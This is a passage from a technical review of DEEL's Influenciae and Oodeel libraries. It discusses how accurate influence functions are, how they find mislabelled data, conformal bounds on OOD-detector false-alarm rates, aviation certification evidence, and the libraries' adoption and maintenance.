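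*Influence functions for global explainability of deep neural networks* (Fouilhé, 2023), a report on an internship at DEEL, gives another reason to use only the last layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the remaining weights, as the derivation requires. Fouilhé preferred the exact inverse whenever it fitted in memory, because it is calculated once for the whole model, whereas an approximate method solves a new optimisation problem for every influence value. For larger matrices he used conjugate gradient, an iterative method that never builds the inverse. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, LiSSA, another iterative method, often needs thousands of steps for an accurate result.

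A last-layer calculation saves computation, but it treats the network's features as fixed, so it leaves out any effect an example had on those features during training.

### Other methods in the library

Plain influence scores often make poor explanations because the same few training examples score highly across predictions. *AIDE* (2024) attributes this to mislabelled and ambiguous examples, which shape the decision boundary so strongly that they tend to appear as explanations for any prediction. RelatIF reduces the problem by dividing an example's influence on a prediction by the size of its overall effect on the model's parameters. Examples that matter mainly for that prediction then rank higher.

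To estimate a group's influence, the first-order method adds up the influence of its members, and the second-order method also accounts for interactions between pairs. The difference matters most when the group is a large share of the data. In the example with four numbers, adding the separate estimates for 3 and 10 gives an estimated mean of 2.75 without them, but the true mean is 1.5. Fouilhé reports that in deep networks the second-order method improves the approximation only marginally and requires more computation.

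Arnoldi iteration reduces the cost of a large Hessian by finding the few directions in which the loss curves most and calculating influence only along those. TracIn avoids the Hessian altogether. It uses copies of the model saved during training and adds up the products of two examples' gradients, weighted by the learning rate $\eta_t$ at each saved point $t$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

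Here a positive value means that $z$ helped, which is the opposite of what it means in the earlier formula. TracIn is of little use if the team kept only the final model.

The two representer-point methods split a class score into contributions from individual training examples. The L2 version needs a last layer trained with a penalty on large weights, and it can rank the training examples in the same order for every test image that the model assigns to the same class. The local Jacobian expansion version avoids that extra training by expanding around the weights the model already has.

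DEEL developed the boundary-based score by adapting DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter a classifier's prediction. DEEL's version changes the model's weights instead and measures how far they must move before the prediction changes. A short distance means the prediction is fragile, which is a reason to look at that example more closely. The README lists influence between two examples as available for every method, but Fouilhé points out that the boundary-based score can't be defined for a pair.

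### DEEL's own experiments

In *Leveraging Influence Functions for Dataset Exploration and Cleaning*, Picard, Vigouroux and colleagues (2022) used influence functions for two tasks. The first was to find complex regions in the input space of a neural network meant to replace ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that stores its manoeuvre advice in very large tables. No labels marked these regions, and the goal was to find them so that a domain expert could examine them. The second task was to find mislabelled images in CIFAR-10. They described the results as promising.

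The ACAS Xu work suggests a use for self-influence other than finding errors. Fouilhé cites the 2022 paper's observation that the examples with the highest self-influence lie at the decision boundary. For a collision-avoidance network, these would be encounters in which a small change in position or speed changes the advice, perhaps from a left turn to a right turn. Engineers could then add training data or test cases for such encounters, even if every label is correct.

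In his internship, Fouilhé tried to go from single examples to groups that a model treats alike. He started with a seed example and repeatedly added the example with the most influence on the group so far. His toy dataset had two classes of points in a plane, with one class split into two clusters. Starting from the centre of the left cluster, the method added all of that cluster before any point from the other.

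This success was limited, partly because he had chosen a training set-up likely to separate the clusters, after finding that the type of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting) changed which points were influential. He also had no reliable way to decide when the method should stop adding points. When he added points at random, average influence peaked at the edge of a cluster. His method added the most influential points first, so the average began to fall before the whole cluster had been added.

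On CIFAR-10 the groups varied with the model and its initialisation. His simplest network was the worst classifier but produced the groups that looked most coherent. He then took a car image with known near-duplicates in the training set. A nearest-neighbour search in feature space found them easily, but the influence method missed them whether he searched for the highest or the lowest influence. One hand-picked image can't establish how often the method fails, but it suggests that a team looking for duplicates should start with feature distance, which also takes much less computation.

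Fouilhé also tried to extend the boundary-based score to groups. The optimisation often failed, so he replaced it with a simpler procedure that trained the model against its original objective until the predictions changed. This procedure worked better for trucks than for aeroplanes. In one run on dogs, it failed for every candidate, so some of the images it added were effectively random.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

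Influence estimates are often inaccurate in deep networks. Fouilhé summarises the best-known criticism, by Basu, Pope and Feizi, who found that accuracy depends on the initialisation, the training procedure, network size and the choice of test point. Accuracy was very poor on datasets as large as ImageNet.

Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. This function describes how the finished model changes when one removes an example's effect while keeping the weights and the other predictions close to their original values. Influence functions estimate this change fairly well, even if training stopped before the network reached a minimum of the loss. Fouilhé accepts the reply and argues that finding influential or mislabelled examples doesn't depend on matching a full retraining.

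That reply is convincing for bad labels, because a reviewer can check each label directly, so a poor estimate wastes some time but doesn't corrupt the data. It is weaker for explanations. Saying that a model misread a runway because of 20 particular images is a claim about what the model would have done without them, and only retraining, or a good estimate of its result, can test that.

Retraining is a noisy standard because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed this noise by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data. They dropped random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained a small ResNet and compared the actual test losses with the predicted ones. Predictions from existing methods had a correlation of about 0.25 with the actual losses. MAGIC, which calculates influence exactly by working backwards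 through every training step, reached 0.96.

First-order estimates can therefore be accurate in a deep network if the removal is small. Much of the error seems to come from the shortcuts other methods take to avoid following the training process. Influenciae doesn't include MAGIC, which isn't a simple replacement for those methods. Explaining each prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects.

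Zhu and Cangelosi found somewhat higher correlations for influence functions, from 0.43 on food photographs to 0.50 on handwritten digits. They removed random halves of the training set, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for MAGIC. A correlation of 0.5 is enough for a rough ranking but not for predicting the effect of a particular removal.

Using only the last layer doesn't fully solve the problem either. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regression, a convex model much like a classifier's last layer, on fixed image, text and audio features. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removing examples, most severely when the model had about as many parameters as examples, or more. One dataset had 2,048 features and 1,800 images. *Newfluence*, also from 2025, reached a similar conclusion about models with many parameters. Correcting for leverage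 made the estimates much more accurate with little extra computation, but this correction isn't among the methods listed for Influenciae. The correction could also change the ranking of examples, since leverage differs between them and the plain formula underestimates unusual ones most.

### Self-influence and other signals of bad data

Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST training set of handwritten digits by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 images to be mislabelled or ambiguous. This is a good result for a short review list, but an ambiguous digit isn't necessarily an error, and the test didn't measure how many errors ranked lower.

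*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) reports a broader comparison on three image and three tabular datasets. It calculates influence with TracIn on the last layer and derives four scores from it. Self-influence was the best at finding randomly changed labels. Summing an example's influence over a clean validation set did worst, because positive and negative values cancelled out.

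Self-influence did worse when few labels were wrong, and much worse when all the errors were in one class. That can easily happen in practice, for example if an annotator misunderstands one category. The test was also easier than cleaning real data, because the researchers set the cut-off using the true number of bad examples, which a team cleaning its own data wouldn't know.

None of the four scores reliably found anomalies. In one test the researchers put clothing pictures into the digit dataset and gave them a digit label. The network learned to classify these pictures with 100% accuracy, and the scores failed to separate them from the real digits.

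The formula for the last layer suggests why. If $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $y$ the label written as a one and zeros, and $f$ the feature vector, the gradient is

$$\nabla L=(p-y)f^\top$$

Once the model fits an example well, $p$ is close to $y$ and the gradient is nearly zero, however strange the image is. A consistent group of wrong labels can go undetected for the same reason, since its examples make each other easier to learn. A mislabelled example can also lose its high score late in training, once the network has memorised it.

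TracIn may partly avoid this last problem because it includes earlier stages of training. *f-INE* (2025) reports a test on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong. TracIn found almost as many of the wrong labels as the paper's new method, which beat ordinary influence functions by 3.83% on average. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) offers another approach for teams that have a validation set with trustworthy labels. Its method moves the model to a region where the validation loss is flat, then scores training examples by their effect on the validation set. It beat earlier estimators in nearly every test of mislabelled-image detection.

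A team may not need influence at all, because the difference $p-y$ in the gradient formula is large for the same examples that have a high training loss, and computing loss takes one pass through the data with no Hessian. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis, but they didn't compare the two in their experiments. A team can compare them on its own data by changing a few hundred labels, retraining, and counting how many of the changed labels each method ranks in the top $N$, where $N$ is the number of examples its experts can review. The changed labels should include both random errors and plausible confusions concentrated in one class. If self-influence finds no more of them than loss does, loss is the better choice because it is simpler.

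## What the libraries can add to a certification case, and who uses them

A team that includes an Oodeel detector in a certification case will have to state the detector's false-alarm rate, because every false alarm interrupts a function that was working. The team can only estimate that rate from a finite calibration set, and a different set would have given a different threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) showed how much the rate varies and proposed versions of AUROC and FPR95 that account for this variation.

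### How far the false-alarm rate can be from its target

They treat detection as a statistical test of whether a new image $x$ comes from the ID distribution. The p-value is the probability that an ID image would score at least as high as $x$. Nobody knows the whole distribution, so they estimate this probability from $n$ calibration images $x_i$ with scores $s(x_i)$:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

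A small p-value means that few calibration images look as unfamiliar as the new one. The inequality in the paper's p-value formula is reversed, which would give the smallest p-values to the most familiar images. It is correct in the paper's later formula for the false-positive rate.

If a team flags every image with a p-value of 5% or less, its false-alarm rate will be at most 5% on average over all the calibration sets it might have drawn. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's scores into statements with a known error rate. It holds however well or badly the detector performs. The calibration images must be separate from the training data and exchangeable with later ID images, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but 999 consecutive frames from a few landings would not.

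An average over calibration sets is little comfort to a team that has only one. For a particular set, the true false-alarm rate $F$ at a target $\tau$ follows a known distribution, provided that scores don't tie:

$$F\sim\text{Beta}(\ell,\;n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor (n+1)\tau\rfloor$$

With 999 calibration images and a 5% target, $\ell$ is 50 and the distribution is Beta(50, 950). The detector flags any image that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. The table shows the range that contains the true rate for about 95% of calibration sets.

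| Calibration images | True false-alarm rate, 5% target |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

On 100,000 ordinary images, a team with 999 calibration images could therefore see between 3,700 and 6,400 false alarms even if it did everything correctly. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the team can use the 39th-highest calibration score as the threshold instead of the 50th. The average rate then falls to 3.9%, but the detector will miss somewhat more unfamiliar images.

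Novello and colleagues checked the formula on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, which has more than 530,000 extra images. They divided these into 53 sets of 10,000 and used each set in turn for calibration, with a target rate of 10%. The remaining images, more than 520,000, gave a close approximation of the true rate. The 53 rates varied almost exactly as the formula predicts. For sets of this size, it predicts that about 95% of the rates should fall between 9.4% and 10.6%.

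### Conservative versions of AUROC and FPR95

The same uncertainty affects published test results, because AUROC and FPR95 both depend on false-positive rates measured on a finite set of ID images. The remedy is to replace each measured rate with a higher one, $\text{FPR}^+$, chosen so that

$$P\big[\text{FPR}(t)\le \text{FPR}^+(t)\text{ for every threshold }t\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the correction is too small. Conformal AUROC is the area under the curve drawn with the corrected rates, and conformal FPR95 is the ordinary FPR95 after correction. Both are deliberately pessimistic, so they aren't necessarily closer to the truth than the ordinary figures.

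Novello and colleagues recalculated results from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection, using a ResNet18 and $\delta=0.01$. AUROC fell by between 0.8 and 2.0 points, and FPR95 typically rose by two or three. Three of their results, in percent, are:

| Detector and test | AUROC | Conformal AUROC | FPR95 | Conformal FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN, CIFAR-10 near-OOD | 90.7 | 89.7 | 34.5 | 36.7 |
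| MLS, CIFAR-100 near-OOD | 81.0 | 79.6 | 55.5 | 57.7 |
| VIM, ImageNet-200 far-OOD | 91.5 | 90.1 | 26.9 | 29.8 |

This is a small sacrifice for a figure that an assessor can treat as cautious, but it is larger than many of the differences between leading detectors. On CIFAR-10 far-OOD, for example, VIM beat DKNN by 0.04 points.

The corrections were much larger on ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection with many small datasets. With $\delta=0.05$, most corrections lowered the AUROC of the 13 detectors tested by 4 to 20 points. The most extreme one lowered a score of 1.00 to 0.22, a lower bound too weak to be of practical use. A team with only a few hundred test images will probably need more data to support a strong claim.

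None of this limits how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses. The guarantee depends on new ID images resembling the calibration images, but OOD images come from a different distribution, so their scores could be anything. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy the 5% guarantee and catch only 5% of OOD images. The conformal metrics have the same limit, because they correct the false-positive rate but leave the detection rate as measured on whichever OOD images the team chose. Wisell and Sekeh point out that researchers often assume a detector's benchmark performance will hold in deployment, but no calibration set of ID images can justify that assumption.

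### From library output to certification evidence

Novello and colleagues report in their combination study that several certification authorities consider OOD detection an essential step in certifying machine learning. That is a reason to include a detector, but it doesn't show that a particular detector is good enough. The table lists an assessor's likely questions alongside what the libraries produce.

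| Question | What the libraries can provide | What the team must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system inside its ODD? | A score for how unfamiliar the image looks (Oodeel) | That position, attitude and other written limits hold, using other sensors |
| How often will the monitor interrupt a working system? | Scores from which the team can bound the false-alarm rate (Oodeel) | That the calibration images resemble those in service |
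| Will it catch dangerous inputs? | Detection rates on chosen OOD datasets (Oodeel) | That these datasets cover the credible hazards |
| Are the labels correct? | A ranked list of suspect examples (Influenciae) | The error rate among examples nobody reviewed |
| Is the dataset complete? | Warnings about new images unlike the training data (Oodeel) | That every part of the ODD has enough data |

Influenciae can help experts find wrong labels, but it can't measure how many remain. Suppose experts review the 200 highest-ranked images in a set of 50,000 and find 80 wrong labels. Correcting them improves the dataset, but the result doesn't give the error rate in the other 49,800, because the 200 were chosen for being suspicious. A sensible plan would therefore also check a random sample of the remainder. If experts check 300 of those images at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident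 that fewer than 1% of the remaining labels are wrong.

Completeness is even harder to assess, since influence scores exist only for examples already in the dataset. If a runway detector has no training images of wet tarmac, no ranking of its training images will reveal the gap. Oodeel could help if the team collects images independently, for instance from test flights, and looks for groups with high out-of-distribution scores. Such a group would be good evidence of a gap, but low scores throughout would be much weaker evidence of completeness, because the detector might be insensitive to the missing condition.

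EASA may exempt tools from qualification if they are fully and independently verified, but this exemption would apply differently to the two libraries. An expert who checks each label that Influenciae flags verifies those suggestions. But if the team uses the ranking to justify not checking the other labels, it is relying on the tool without that verification.

A team could use Oodeel only on the ground, to examine data. If it instead uses one of Oodeel's detectors as an in-flight monitor, the detector becomes part of the aircraft system and its developers must meet the requirements for airborne software. That probably means reimplementing the detector, since Oodeel depends on PyTorch or TensorFlow. ANITI lists a separate tool, ACETONE, which is designed with avionics certification in mind and generates C code for neural networks with a guaranteed worst-case execution time. DKNN's stored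 training features would also require more memory and time.

ANITI lists Oodeel under "operational domain" and Influenciae under "verification and validation", which reasonably describe where each could help. Neither library's README describes an assurance case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. IRT Saint Exupéry presents both as tools for building dependable machine learning but names no certified product that uses them.

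### The runway demonstration

The closest public link between Oodeel and an aircraft function is a demonstration that Novello presented to ANITI's industrial partners in March 2024. It used the runway dataset LARD and FCOS, a network that proposes boxes around objects. Object detectors raise a problem that classifiers don't, because one image can contain both a familiar runway and an unfamiliar object that the network wrongly detects as another runway, and a single score for the image can't separate the two.

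Novello therefore scored each proposed box by its embedding, the vector of features that the network computes for that box, and filtered out the boxes that looked unfamiliar. He did this with a custom class that inherits from one of Oodeel's built-in detectors and overrides a few of its methods, which shows that an engineer can adapt the library to object detection with modest effort. Unlike for the circuit-board and satellite tests in the same presentation, the slides give no detection or false-alarm rates for LARD, so they don't establish how well the filter works.

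A team would need those figures because filtering can remove a false runway detection but may also delete a correct box around a runway with unusual markings. It can't restore a runway that FCOS missed. The *Oodeel* page for version 0.4.0 still lists object detection as a future extension, so anyone who wants it has to write and test the adaptation themselves.

### Who uses the libraries

Most of the documented use is DEEL's own. Besides the study of detector combinations, Novello and colleagues used Oodeel in the conformal paper to build prediction sets, which are lists of classes that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. They adapted OOD scores to give one value per class, then calibrated them on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sets had to contain the right class 99.5% of the time, those built from Mahalanobis scores averaged 1.85 classes, compared with 2.44 for the usual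 softmax scores. At 95% the advantage disappeared. Having many detectors behind one interface saves a lot of work in research like this.

DEEL also uses Oodeel in its master class on OOD detection, a free set of notebooks, with solutions, in which students apply the main detectors, interpret the metrics and practise choosing a method. Students can run the notebooks in Google Colab or on their own computers. DEEL's instructions for the second option download the repository of a different course, `uq-masterclass`, so the address needs to be changed to `ood-masterclass`.

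Use by companies is harder to establish. ANITI has held technical sessions on both libraries for its industrial partners. *GROOD* (2023), a DEEL paper on another OOD detector, acknowledges support from Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier. This shows that aerospace companies will help fund research on the problem, but not that any of them runs Oodeel on a product. Companies could also be using either library internally without saying so.

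Outside researchers have cited DEEL's work. The citation by Lee and Kang shows interest in the research but not use of the software. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, present a rival library for data attribution, the wider field that includes influence functions. They cite Influenciae as one of three existing libraries and compare its features with those of their own.

The public figures suggest a small audience. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded the following for the two libraries:

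| | Oodeel | Influenciae |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars, May 2024 | 46 | 50 |
| GitHub stars, spring 2025 | 56 | 63 |
| Copies (forks) on GitHub, spring 2025 | 2 | 5 |
| Downloads in one month, spring 2024 | 47 | 44 |

Stars are bookmarks and a poor measure of serious use, but comparisons with similar projects are still informative. Xplique, DEEL's library for explaining neural networks, had 689 stars in mid-2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *explainable ai* listing. DEEL can evidently reach a larger audience, so its name alone doesn't explain these two libraries' low figures. Kronfluence, a newer influence library, had 96 downloads in a month, and tree-influence, for models built from decision trees, had 316, according to spring 2024 figures from Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "influence-functions" keyword* listing.

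### Are they still maintained?

Oodeel is better maintained. Ecosyste.ms recorded a code change in April 2025, when the README listed tests with PyTorch versions up to 2.0. By February 2026, version 0.4.0 was available on PyPI, the main Python package index, with tests up to PyTorch 2.6. Such updates are routine, but they suggest that the project has not been abandoned. DEEL also built its separate benchmarking tool around the library.

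Influenciae seems to have stalled. DEEL released version 0.3.0 in spring 2024. In May 2025, nine issues were open and the code had not changed since 18 April 2024. The README lists support for TensorFlow 2.7 to 2.9 and Python 3.7 to 3.10. Influenciae's record doesn't match IRT Saint Exupéry's statement that DEEL puts a lot of attention into maintaining its tools. A team that wants to use Influenciae should pin the versions of all its dependencies, run the library's own tests before starting and expect to fix some problems itself.

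### Alternatives, and the cost of TensorFlow

In his 2024 presentation, Novello compared Oodeel with its main rivals, OpenOOD and PyTorch-OOD. OpenOOD covers more methods, including some that require retraining, but he considered it less flexible, harder to use and closer to benchmarking software than to a library. He described PyTorch-OOD, which also includes training-based methods, as coherent and easy to use. Both work only with PyTorch. According to UW-Madison Data Science's *PyTorch OOD*, PyTorch-OOD also handles segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel.

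Oodeel's clearest advantage is that it supports TensorFlow as well as PyTorch, so a team with classifiers in both frameworks can compare them using one interface. The advantage is smaller for a team that uses only PyTorch. PyTorch-OOD has the wider scope, OpenOOD is the natural choice for comparing a new method with published results, and Oodeel suits a team that wants a compact set of post-hoc detectors and code that is easy to modify.

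Influenciae works only with TensorFlow, which Deng and colleagues argue limits its applicability. They built their own library, dattri, for PyTorch. It covers the same main families of methods and adds TRAK, which uses a simplified approximation of the network and compresses the gradients by random projection. dattri also has benchmarks for images, text and music, with three ways to measure accuracy, while Influenciae had one benchmark, finding wrong labels in image classification.

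In the dattri benchmarks, TRAK performed best for neural networks in most settings, while influence functions did well on linear models. No tested method, including TRAK, predicted the effect of removing a single example from a neural network much better than chance. Switching from Influenciae to dattri would therefore give a team better tools for ranking and testing, but the team still couldn't safely claim to an assessor that one training image caused one error. Influenciae has some methods that dattri's 2024 list lacks, notably RelatIF, second-order group influence and DEEL's boundary-based score.

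To use Influenciae on a whole network, a PyTorch team would have to rebuild the model in TensorFlow, copy the weights and show that both versions give the same outputs and gradients. TracIn would require this for every saved copy of the model. In a certification project, the team would also have to document and defend each conversion.

Last-layer analysis should take less work. The team can export the features of every training image from PyTorch, build a one-layer TensorFlow model with the original last-layer weights, and run Influenciae on that. It would only need to check that the small model reproduces the original logits and loss. This makes Influenciae usable for a limited search for bad labels, but a PyTorch team starting from scratch would probably do better with dattri.
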